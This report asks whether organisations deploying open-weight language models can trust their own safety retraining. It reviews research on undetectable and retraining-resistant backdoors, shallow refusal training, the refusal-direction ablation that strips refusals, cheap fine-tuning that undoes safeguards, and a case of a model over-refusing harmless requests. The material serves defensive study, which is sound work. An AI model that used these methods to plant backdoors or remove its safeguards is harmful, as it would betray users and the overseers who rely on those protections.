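# Should deployers trust safety retraining of models they did not train?

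## The deployer's position and the tools it has

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, usually without its training data. Many organisations now build products on such models instead of training their own or renting access to a closed one. The organisation that trained and released the model is its supplier, and an organisation that uses it in its own products or operations is a deployer. A deployer that dislikes the model's behaviour can train it further or edit its parameters. Safety retraining is any such work meant to make the model safer, from teaching it to decline harmful requests to removing a hidden behaviour that someone planted. The question is whether the deployer can rely on the result when it never saw how the supplier trained the model.

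### What a download contains

A language model is a large network of connected processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. Pre-training runs the model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes the base model for use, with far less computing and much more human labour. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, while how it answers, including which requests it declines, comes largely from post-training. A deployer that retrains a model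 is in effect adding another round of post-training after the supplier's.

The deployer downloads the weights, the code needed to run them, a licence and usually some documentation. The supplier normally does not release the training data or the training code. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with code for running the model but none for training it. There are exceptions, such as BLOOM, for which the BigScience project released the weights, data and code. A deployer is also unlikely to have an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved before some stage of training) that it can trust independently. Suppliers often publish the base model alongside the finished one, but both come from the same supplier, and anything introduced during pre-training is in both.

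The deployer cannot search the training data for suspicious documents or rerun the training with a doubtful part left out. It therefore cannot use one of the better protections, which is to remove harmful examples from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist later harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Filtering can also take little computing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe a method that used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model. They add that results vary, and that one attempt to apply filtering to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss did not work.

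The supplier is also not always the last party to have changed the files. People often modify and redistribute open-weight models several times, sometimes across jurisdictions, and Casper and colleagues point out that a long chain of this kind gives any single participant more chance to introduce something harmful.

### How common the position is

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of open-weight models from China. Over seven months the committees had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding platform Cursor. The models were attractive because they were cheap, easy to customise and good at the work, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

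Companies already use models trained by others on a considerable scale. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model it sells under its own name, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run.

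The three firms are case studies, not a survey, and the committees are arguing for American alternatives to Chinese models. Wider counts also suggest that Chinese models are popular. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees put Chinese models at 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading repository of open models. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* cites a Mozilla count in which seven of the ten most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. The technical difficulty does not depend on the country, though, because deployers of American open-weight models usually lack the training data too.

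Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, so neither has a contract under which it could demand the training recipe. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, while it could switch away from most of its other uses almost at once. Where switching is that easy, a deployer with doubts about a model can stop using it, so retraining matters most for models that are hard to replace.

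### The tools

The simplest tool is supervised fine-tuning. The deployer writes or collects prompts *x* with the answers *y* it wants, then makes those answers more probable by training the model's weights to lower the average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*). In refusal training, the deployer pairs harmful requests with refusals, and usually mixes in ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

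In preference or reinforcement training, the deployer supplies judgements instead of example answers. The model produces several responses, people or another program score them, and training makes the better-scored ones more likely. This suits qualities that are easier to recognise than to write out, but a response can be scored only if the model produces it during training.

Small adapters let a deployer do either kind of training with fewer resources. The best known is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes the supplier's weights and trains a small correction to them. If a layer's weights form a table *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, full fine-tuning can change all 16.8 million of them. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, with about 131,000 numbers between them, and the layer then computes with *W* + *BA*. If the deployer ships the adapter as a separate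 file, anyone can run the supplier's original model by leaving the adapter off.

Unlearning is training meant to delete particular knowledge or behaviour while keeping the rest. A common method trains the model on two collections of text, changing its predictions or internal signals on the material to forget while preserving them on the material to keep.

A deployer can also edit weights directly, with little or no training. It can set chosen connections to zero, cancel a pattern of internal activity associated with an unwanted behaviour, or average the weights with those of another model. Such edits are quick, but the deployer has to know what to look for inside the network, and people can also use the same operations to remove a model's refusals.

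### Capability, tendency and backdoor

"Is the model safe?" runs together several worries, and evidence that settles one of them may be nearly worthless for another.

One risk is dangerous capability. The model may know how to do something harmful, such as writing attack software, and a user may get it to do so. The deployer needs to know the most the model can be made to do, and a model that refuses a thousand direct requests may still be fully capable of the task. The relevant evidence therefore comes from elicitation, a deliberate effort to bring out the model's best performance through prompting or further training.

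The supplier's training may also have left the model with unwanted tendencies that nobody intended, such as flattering users, slanting certain topics or writing careless code. These tendencies show up in ordinary use at some rate, which a deployer can estimate before and after retraining from a sample of realistic inputs. The sample has to cover the right situations, and the House committees warn that these models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

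A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trained into a model to appear only when a particular trigger is present, such as a word, a phrase, a date or a whole situation. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the behaviour. They can compute it in an experiment because they planted the trigger themselves. A deployer does not know the trigger, or whether there is one, and when the trigger is absent a backdoored model may look exactly like a clean one. Whoever planted the backdoor may be the supplier, someone who slipped poisoned text into the supplier's data, or a third party who modified and reposted the weights.

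The same retraining can therefore succeed in one respect and fail in another. Refusal training might nearly eliminate harmful answers to ordinary prompts but leave the underlying capability and a backdoor intact.

### Suppression, removal and access to the weights

Retraining can suppress a capability, so that the model stops showing it, or remove it, so that nobody can restore it with little data and computing. The two look alike from the outside, because in both cases the model fails to produce the harmful output when asked. The difference can show when someone trains the model a little more and the suppressed knowledge returns, an effect known as relearning. The definition of removal limits data and computing because, with enough of both, a developer can teach a model almost anything, including things it never knew. Casper and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, conclude that knowledge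 is hard to remove or substantially modify once a model has absorbed it, which is a reason to assume that retraining has only suppressed a capability until someone shows that it was removed.

Whether suppression is good enough depends heavily on who can access the weights. If the deployer keeps the retrained model on its own servers and users only send it text, an attacker is limited to clever prompting. The deployer can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, block accounts and replace the model if something goes wrong. If the deployer ships the weights inside a device, installs them on a customer's machines or publishes them, an attacker can switch off the filters and retrain the model in private. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that practical defences can only make this harder. Undoing them can be very cheap. The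 House committees, as Bot Mutiny recounts, cite a case in which someone cut the refusal rate of a model by the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. A deployer that lets customers fine-tune its model through an interface is somewhere in between, because it gives them some power to retrain the model but not the weights themselves.

A closed interface helps a deployer of an open-weight model, but less than it helps a company that trained its own model in secret, because the supplier's original is still public. Anyone who wants the dangerous capability can download the original instead of using the deployer's product, so the deployer's retraining protects its own service but hardly changes what is available in the world. An attacker can also study the original at leisure and try the resulting attacks on the retrained version. Bengio and colleagues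 note that people may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, and a deployer's retrained version is about as similar to the original as a model can be.

Keeping the weights private does not protect against backdoors. Whoever planted one already knows the trigger and needs only to put it in text the model reads, perhaps a customer message or a web page.

### Who answers for a modified model

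The European Union has the most explicit rule on when a modifier takes over a supplier's duties. Its AI Act places obligations on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly the organisation that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), somebody else who modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change makes a significant difference to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

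The deployer often does not know that figure because the supplier never disclosed it. If the deployer cannot estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold, counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer). The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Ordinary safety retraining uses far less compute than this. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so retraining a model of 30 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. The deployer would have to train that model on about 185 billion tokens to pass even the lower fixed threshold. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

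The amount of computing used to modify a model is only a rough measure of the effect on safety, since removing the refusals from Zhipu's model cost just $4,400. The one-third figure is only indicative, and a case-by-case assessment could in principle find a significant change in systemic risk below it. But a deployer can usually alter a model's safety behaviour thoroughly without becoming its provider. If it does become the provider, its duties cover only the modification. It must document the change and have a copyright policy and public summary for the data it added. If the model has systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on the full duties to assess and mitigate that risk and must notify the Commission.

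A deployer that stays below the line can still have responsibilities under the Act. If it builds the model into a product, it may be the provider of the resulting AI *system*, which has separate requirements. It may also become the provider of an unmodified model if the supplier has clearly excluded the EU market and the deployer brings a product containing the model to that market. The deployer also cannot rely on the Act to obtain information missing from the download, because suppliers of models under a genuinely free and open-source licence do not have to give documentation to the companies that build on them, unless the model carries systemic risk. These suppliers must still publish a summary of the training content, but it provides much less information than the data itself.

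As of December 2026, the rules for model providers are in force, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Amendments to the Act that took effect in July postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The computing thresholds may still change, because the Commission included a review of them in its priorities for the year, as LexisNexis reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act, which only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret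 with authority, and they do not cover liability law. Staying under the one-third threshold therefore does not settle who is liable when a retrained model injures someone.

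## What mathematics says about retraining against hidden behaviour

Retraining changes a model only in response to the retraining examples, and a deployer who does not know a backdoor's trigger will almost never include that trigger in them. Whether retraining disturbs the backdoor then depends on how much triggered and ordinary behaviour rely on the same weights.

### The zero-gradient argument

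Let *θ* stand for all the model's weights, *q*(*x*) for the share of input *x* in the deployer's data, and ℓ(*θ*; *x*) for the model's error on *x*. Training lowers the average error

*L*(*θ*) = Σₓ *q*(*x*) ℓ(*θ*; *x*).

At each step the training program computes the gradient, which is the direction in which this average rises fastest, and moves the weights a small distance *η* the opposite way:

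*θ* ← *θ* − *η* Σₓ *q*(*x*) ∇ℓ(*θ*; *x*).

An input with *q*(*x*) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, however badly the model behaves on it. It does not follow that the model's behaviour on that input stays the same, because ordinary examples may move weights that the triggered behaviour also uses. To a first approximation, one step changes the model's output *f* on a triggered input *x*\* by

−*η* Σₓ *q*(*x*) ∇*f*(*θ*; *x*\*) · ∇ℓ(*θ*; *x*).

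The product of the two gradients measures the overlap between the weights that affect the output on *x*\* and the weights that training on *x* adjusts. The triggered output changes only if these overlap, and the change may be in the wrong direction.

A model with two weights, *a* and *c*, can illustrate this. It gives each request a score *s* = *ah* + *ct*, where *h* is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 otherwise, and *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The model refuses when the score is positive and complies when it is negative. The supplier delivers it with *a* = 1 and *c* = −6. A harmful request without the trigger scores 1, so the model refuses. Adding the trigger lowers the score to −5, so the model complies.

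To make refusals firmer, the deployer trains the model towards a score of 3 on harmful requests without the trigger. With the error ½(*s* − 3)², the gradient for *a* is (*s* − 3)*h*, which starts at −2, and the gradient for the trigger's weight *c* is (*s* − 3)*t* = 0. At a step size of 0.5, *a* goes from 1 to 2, 2.5 and 2.75 and settles at 3, while *c* stays at −6. The score on triggered requests rises from −5 to −3 because they also use *a*, but the model still complies with them. A target of 7 would have raised that score to 1 and produced a refusal, with *c* still at −6.

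Now suppose some ordinary harmful requests, perhaps ones worded a little like the trigger, activate the trigger feature at half strength (*t* = 0.5). The supplied model scores them at 1 − 3 = −2 and complies, an error that training can correct. If the deployer's data contain both these requests and plain harmful ones, all with a target of 3, the only weights that fit are *a* = 3 and *c* = 0. A fully triggered request then scores 3, so retraining has removed the backdoor even though no training example contained the trigger.

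Even with overlap, retraining can fail to weaken the backdoor. Suppose *harmless* requests half-activate the feature, so the supplied model gives them a score of −3. If the deployer's target for them is also −3, the error is zero and training leaves *c* at −6. A target of −4 would push *c* to −8 and strengthen the backdoor.

Different texts share many of a language model's weights, since all text passes through the same layers, but each token also has its own row in the model's input table. If a token is missing from the deployer's data, its row receives no gradient, provided the model does not reuse the table for its output. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an attack, TrojFM, that exploits this by changing only the rows of the trigger's tokens, about two in every ten million weights of Llama-3-8B. It reaches an attack success rate of 93.5% to 98.3%.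 Retraining could still weaken such a backdoor by changing how later layers respond to those rows.

Many training recipes also shrink every weight slightly at each step, whatever the data. This weight decay shrinks the trigger's weights too, but slowly. At a step size of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, 10,000 steps shrink a weight by about 1%, which would take *c* from −6 to −5.94.

### Undetectable backdoors

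In the example, the deployer could find the backdoor by reading two numbers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a malicious trainer can sometimes hide a backdoor from any practical examination. In their setting, the trainer hands over a classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change the classifier's output on any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem) can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one more than negligibly better than by guessing.

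One of their theorems shows that any kind of model can be backdoored so that an examiner who can only query it cannot find a single input on which it differs from the original. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography needs the same assumption. Reading the weights or seeing other triggered inputs does not help anyone without the key find such an input. But reading the weights may reveal that there is a backdoor, because the construction is not designed to hide it there. The deployer of an open-weight model might therefore discover the backdoor and still be unable to trigger it.

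A stronger theorem shows that a backdoor can be hidden even from an examiner who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. It applies to much narrower classes of model, networks with one hidden layer built on random features. For the version with cosine units, known as random Fourier features, the theorem assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard in the worst case, an assumption that post-quantum cryptography also relies on. For a version with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, it assumes that detecting a faint sparse pattern in noisy data (sparse PCA) is hard. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A supplier could therefore prove that it ran the stated code on the stated data and still have planted a backdoor, unless the proof also covered the randomness.

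Goldwasser and colleagues also show that further training can completely fail to remove a backdoor. In most natural versions of the query-proof backdoor, the added part is switched off on every input that lacks a valid key. Only whoever planted the backdoor can produce an input with a valid key, so the deployer's data contain none, and the gradient for the added part is zero. The researchers also prove that anyone can rewrite any neural network as one that computes the same function, is larger by at most a constant factor and is one layer deeper, but has a zero gradient for every loss, so gradient descent changes none of its weights.

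A deployer would notice a model like that, because refusal training would have no effect on it either. A backdoor that resists training inside an otherwise trainable model would be harder to notice. But the argument relies on units that switch off completely, and large language models mostly use smooth units whose gradients are rarely exactly zero. It also covers only gradient descent, not direct edits such as cutting connections. The 2022 theorems leave open whether a backdoor hidden from someone who reads the weights can also survive retraining.

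### Hiding from unlimited computing

According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), another weakness of the lattice-based backdoor is that anyone can efficiently craft inputs that fool the model more strongly than the keyholder's do, so the key gives its holder no advantage. The paper's own construction does give the keyholder an advantage, and it hides the backdoor even from an examiner with unlimited computing power.

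The theorem covers deep feedforward networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a frozen matrix of random Gaussian numbers that compresses *n* inputs into *m* values, with *m* much smaller than *n*. The later layers together must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. Under these conditions, the total variation distance between backdoored and honest models is roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This distance limits the advantage of any possible test for telling the models apart. For *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, √(*m*/*n*) is 0.1.

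The key is a pattern *z* that the trainer can add to any input *x* to get a quite different input with almost the same output. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. In a small trial on a single layer with *n* = 100 and *m* = 10, the planted pattern shrank to about 10⁻¹⁰ after passing through the layer, while the best pattern found by three search algorithms shrank only to 0.03. The statistical guarantee does not cover a backdoor that strong, though Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test would find it. The keyholder can make the model treat a changed input like the original, for instance to get something past a filter, but cannot choose the output.

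In this construction, the frozen first layer makes the two inputs nearly identical, so the later layers receive almost the same numbers for both, however the deployer retrains them. The retrained model therefore gives nearly the same output for both inputs unless its later layers greatly amplify tiny differences. If the deployer retrains the first layer too, the theorem no longer guarantees that the backdoor survives.

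### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that cannot be detected may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The approach builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, possibly including 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, such as 40, and has the program compute 17 + 40 = 57, then 25 − 40 = 85 (modulo 100), then 57 + 85 = 42, without ever entering 17 + 25. Each step is wrong at most 15% of the time, so the final answer is right more often than not. Repeating this with many random numbers and taking a majority vote makes an error very unlikely.

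The defence extends this to machine-learning models by querying the supplied model at random points and reconstructing an answer. The aim is a result that is essentially the same whichever accurate model the supplier delivered, so that the supplier's secret choices no longer matter. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this works for three kinds of task:

- **Fourier-heavy functions.** These are sums of parity patterns over yes-or-no inputs in which every pattern present has substantial weight. They include shallow decision trees and functions of a few inputs. The defender uses queries to find the patterns, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled data, and ends up with an entire clean model.
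- **Nearly linear functions.** For each input, the defender queries two random points on a line through it and extrapolates, repeating this and taking the median. It needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input features. The basic version multiplies errors heavily, however. To get within 1 unit on a task with 100 features, the supplied model must be within 1/2,000 of a unit on nearly all inputs.
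- **Nearly polynomial functions.** A similar method works, but the error can grow like a power of the number of features, and the power rises with the polynomial's degree.

In each case, the defender must know the distribution of inputs, the supplied model must be accurate on average, and the correct answers must have the assumed structure. The defender can check accuracy with a modest random sample but has to assume the structure, on the grounds that the correct answers come from nature rather than from the attacker.

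Unlike retraining, these methods are designed to stop the result from depending on what the supplier hid in the model. Fine-tuning starts from the supplier's weights, so its result can still depend on what is hidden in them. The methods have no obvious counterpart for open-ended text, because the distribution of all prompts is unknown, many prompts have no single correct answer, and nobody knows how to work out the right reply to one request from the replies to a few random others.

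### When defence is possible

A deployer could also leave the model unchanged and try to detect the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game. An attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an honest function from some class. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker builds a backdoored function from the same class that is wrong on the trigger and differs from the honest one on at most a share *ε* of inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

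With unlimited computing, the best success rate the defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*dε*)),

where Θ hides a constant factor and *d* is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is. If *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, *dε* is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If *d* is a billion, *dε* is 1,000 and the attacker can hold the defender to guessing.

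The winning strategy is to train new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers, then take a vote among them on the input in question. The backdoor is so rare that most samples contain no examples of it. This strategy is closer to training a replacement from scratch on the supplier's outputs than to fine-tuning the supplier's weights.

With realistic computing power, the defender can still win whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. The defender can also protect decision trees on uniformly random inputs without learning the class, by checking how deep in the tree the input ends up, because a rare backdoor has to sit on an unusually deep branch. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general programs of polynomial size, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation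 scrambles programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically.

The favourable results assume that the trigger is chosen at random, but a real supplier would choose its own. The paper acknowledges that an attacker with that freedom could insert an undetectable backdoor so easily that the game would not be interesting. A random trigger is also a poor model of hidden behaviour that nobody planted, because such behaviour would arise from the training data and the architecture.

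### How far this reaches language models

Some constructions come closer to the models deployers use. In 2024, Kalavasis and co-authors extended undetectable backdoors to a class of language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe the method as far too inefficient for practice. The method also requires even honest models to contain obfuscated circuits. Also in 2024, Draguns and co-authors built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, to make a backdoor that others cannot elicit.

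As Khilar points out, the undetectability theorems assume an attacker who constructs the weights. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels on those examples. Poisoning cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, and if ordinary training can learn the rule from the attacker's labelled examples, a defender with as many such examples can learn it the same way.

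Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with up to 10,000 triggered examples. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a sequence of numbers, the backdoored models distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighting of every position, the models and the reconstructions both stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

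The difficulty for a deployer is getting triggered examples. In a further experiment, Kaneko obtained them by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked well when the trigger was a combination of a few strings, but with ten strings most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy. The search also used the malicious response as its target, and a deployer would not usually know that response. The theorem covers only reconstructing a trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists or removing it.

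What the mathematics implies for a deployer therefore depends on whom the deployer distrusts. An outsider who poisoned the supplier's data through labels alone cannot protect the backdoor cryptographically. At least in principle, the supplier can, because it controls the weights and the random numbers, and so can a third party who edits the weights before reposting them. These proofs show that certain backdoors could exist, but not how many suppliers plant them. They also don't show how often ordinary retraining fails against the cruder backdoors that people install by fine-tuning, which only experiments can measure.

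## Experiments on refusal training

Refusal training is the most familiar kind of safety retraining, and it can work with very little data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, and got harmful answers to 6.2% of them. After they trained the model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, the rate fell to 0%. After further training on 100 harmless examples, it rose to 85.7%. Refusal training was easy to do and to undo for much the same reason, which is that it changes so little of the model.

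### A few tokens deep

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product. If *h*₁ is the first token of a harmful answer to request *x*, and *h*₂… is the rest, then

*p*(*h* | *x*) = *p*(*h*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*h*₂… | *x*, *h*₁).

Training can make this product tiny by shrinking the first factor alone. Suppose the factors start at 0.9 and 0.8, so the answer has a probability of 0.72. If training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability falls to 0.0008. But once the first token is in place, the model still completes the answer with a probability of 0.8.

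Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that suppliers' own safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of a model's answers. They measured how much the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B differed from the base models in the probabilities they gave at each token of a harmful answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. On the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, the Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. An opening like this prevents most harmful answers even in a model with no safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made every answer begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned from ordinary text how a sentence like that continues.

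Nothing in the usual training data extends the change past the opening words of an answer. People do not write example answers that begin with harmful instructions and then turn into a refusal. In preference training, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so there is almost nothing to penalise. As with an unknown trigger, training does not correct behaviour that its examples leave out. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that once a refusal has begun, its later words are easy to predict, so they give training little to correct. It also extends the 2024 account by arguing that an answer can go wrong in the middle as well as at the start.

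*ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that the description still holds for current models. Its method has the model write an assessment of the request and a decision before answering, which spreads the effect of the training over that assessment.

A deployer can also train a model directly to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests and the model's original answers to them. In tests where the first five tokens of the answer were already harmful, the share of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The researchers worked on the finished chat model because Meta had not published its training pipeline. Most deployers also have only the finished model to work with.

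### The refusal direction

Each layer of a model passes on a list of numbers, called activations, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each one depended largely on a single direction in this space. Removing this direction made the models comply with many harmful requests but left them otherwise almost unchanged. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests as well, and one Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

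Later, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to help with crime to pointing out that a question is incomplete. The directions for these kinds of refusal typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left roughly 30% to 50% of refusals in categories such as incomplete questions. A single direction is therefore too simple an explanation for refusal in general, but safety refusals do seem to depend on a small part of the model's activity.

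Recognising harm and refusing also appear to be separate mechanisms. *Minionese* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhao and co-authors that found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

### Intact capability underneath

Before either of these findings, Jain, Kirk and colleagues proposed in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's capabilities intact. They built small transformers for artificial tasks, such as counting how often one symbol occurs in a string, and then fine-tuned them to count a different symbol. Using artificial tasks let them check what had changed inside the models. Fine-tuning had usually added a small transformation, which they called a wrapper, on top of the original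 capability, and a few steps of further training could restore the original behaviour. They warned that practitioners might accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper while training it for an unrelated task.

Toy models are weak evidence about commercial ones, but Guo and colleagues found something similar in a model with 8 billion parameters. After harmless training had broken the model's refusals, its internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew larger. When the researchers replaced the final layer's activations with those from before the harmless training, they recovered 96.9% of the lost margin between refusing and complying. Refusal training had changed which signal was stronger without removing the model's ability to answer harmful requests.

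### Erosion by harmless fine-tuning

Most deployers also train a model for their own work, on harmless data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it to write database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and training it on school mathematics raised it only to 3.3%. The same three tasks hardly affected a Gemma chat model, whose rate rose from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%.

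Guo and colleagues came closest to the deployer's case, because they added their own safety training before customising the models. They customised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The table gives the percentage of HEx-PHI requests that received harmful answers, averaged over two runs.

| Model and added safety examples | Before customising | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
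|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

Training all the weights was harsh. It went through the 100 examples five times and cut the Llama model with 256 safety examples from 66% to 52% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A deployer would probably notice that drop and reject the model. But the corresponding Qwen model lost only three points on MMLU while its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 72.4%, so a good MMLU score does not show that a model still refuses harmful requests.

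The 0% scores before customising were also poor predictors of harmful answers afterwards. After light customisation with LoRA, the Llama model with 256 added safety examples gave ten times as many harmful answers as the one with none. For Qwen, the model with 256 gave fewer than the one with none. Each setting had only two runs, so these differences need to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on them. Choosing the harmless data carefully helped somewhat. In the Llama model with 256 safety examples, the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with safety, by one measure, raised harmful answers to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for 100 random ones.

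Other recent papers also report that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA fine-tuning on school mathematics, though harmful training caused larger ones. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning three audio models on specially selected harmless recordings raised their rate of harmful answers from single digits to as much as 87%.

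Fine-tuning does not always erode refusals. Li, Liu and colleagues tested many methods under common conditions in their May 2026 review, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. They trained two small chat models with LoRA for one epoch on 5,000 Alpaca examples. Llama-3.2-3B refused 82% of harmful requests before this training and 95% after it, while Qwen3-4B went from 100% to 99%. When the researchers deliberately overfitted the same models to a small harmless dataset, refusals fell from 74% to 6% for Llama and from 100% to 22% for Qwen.

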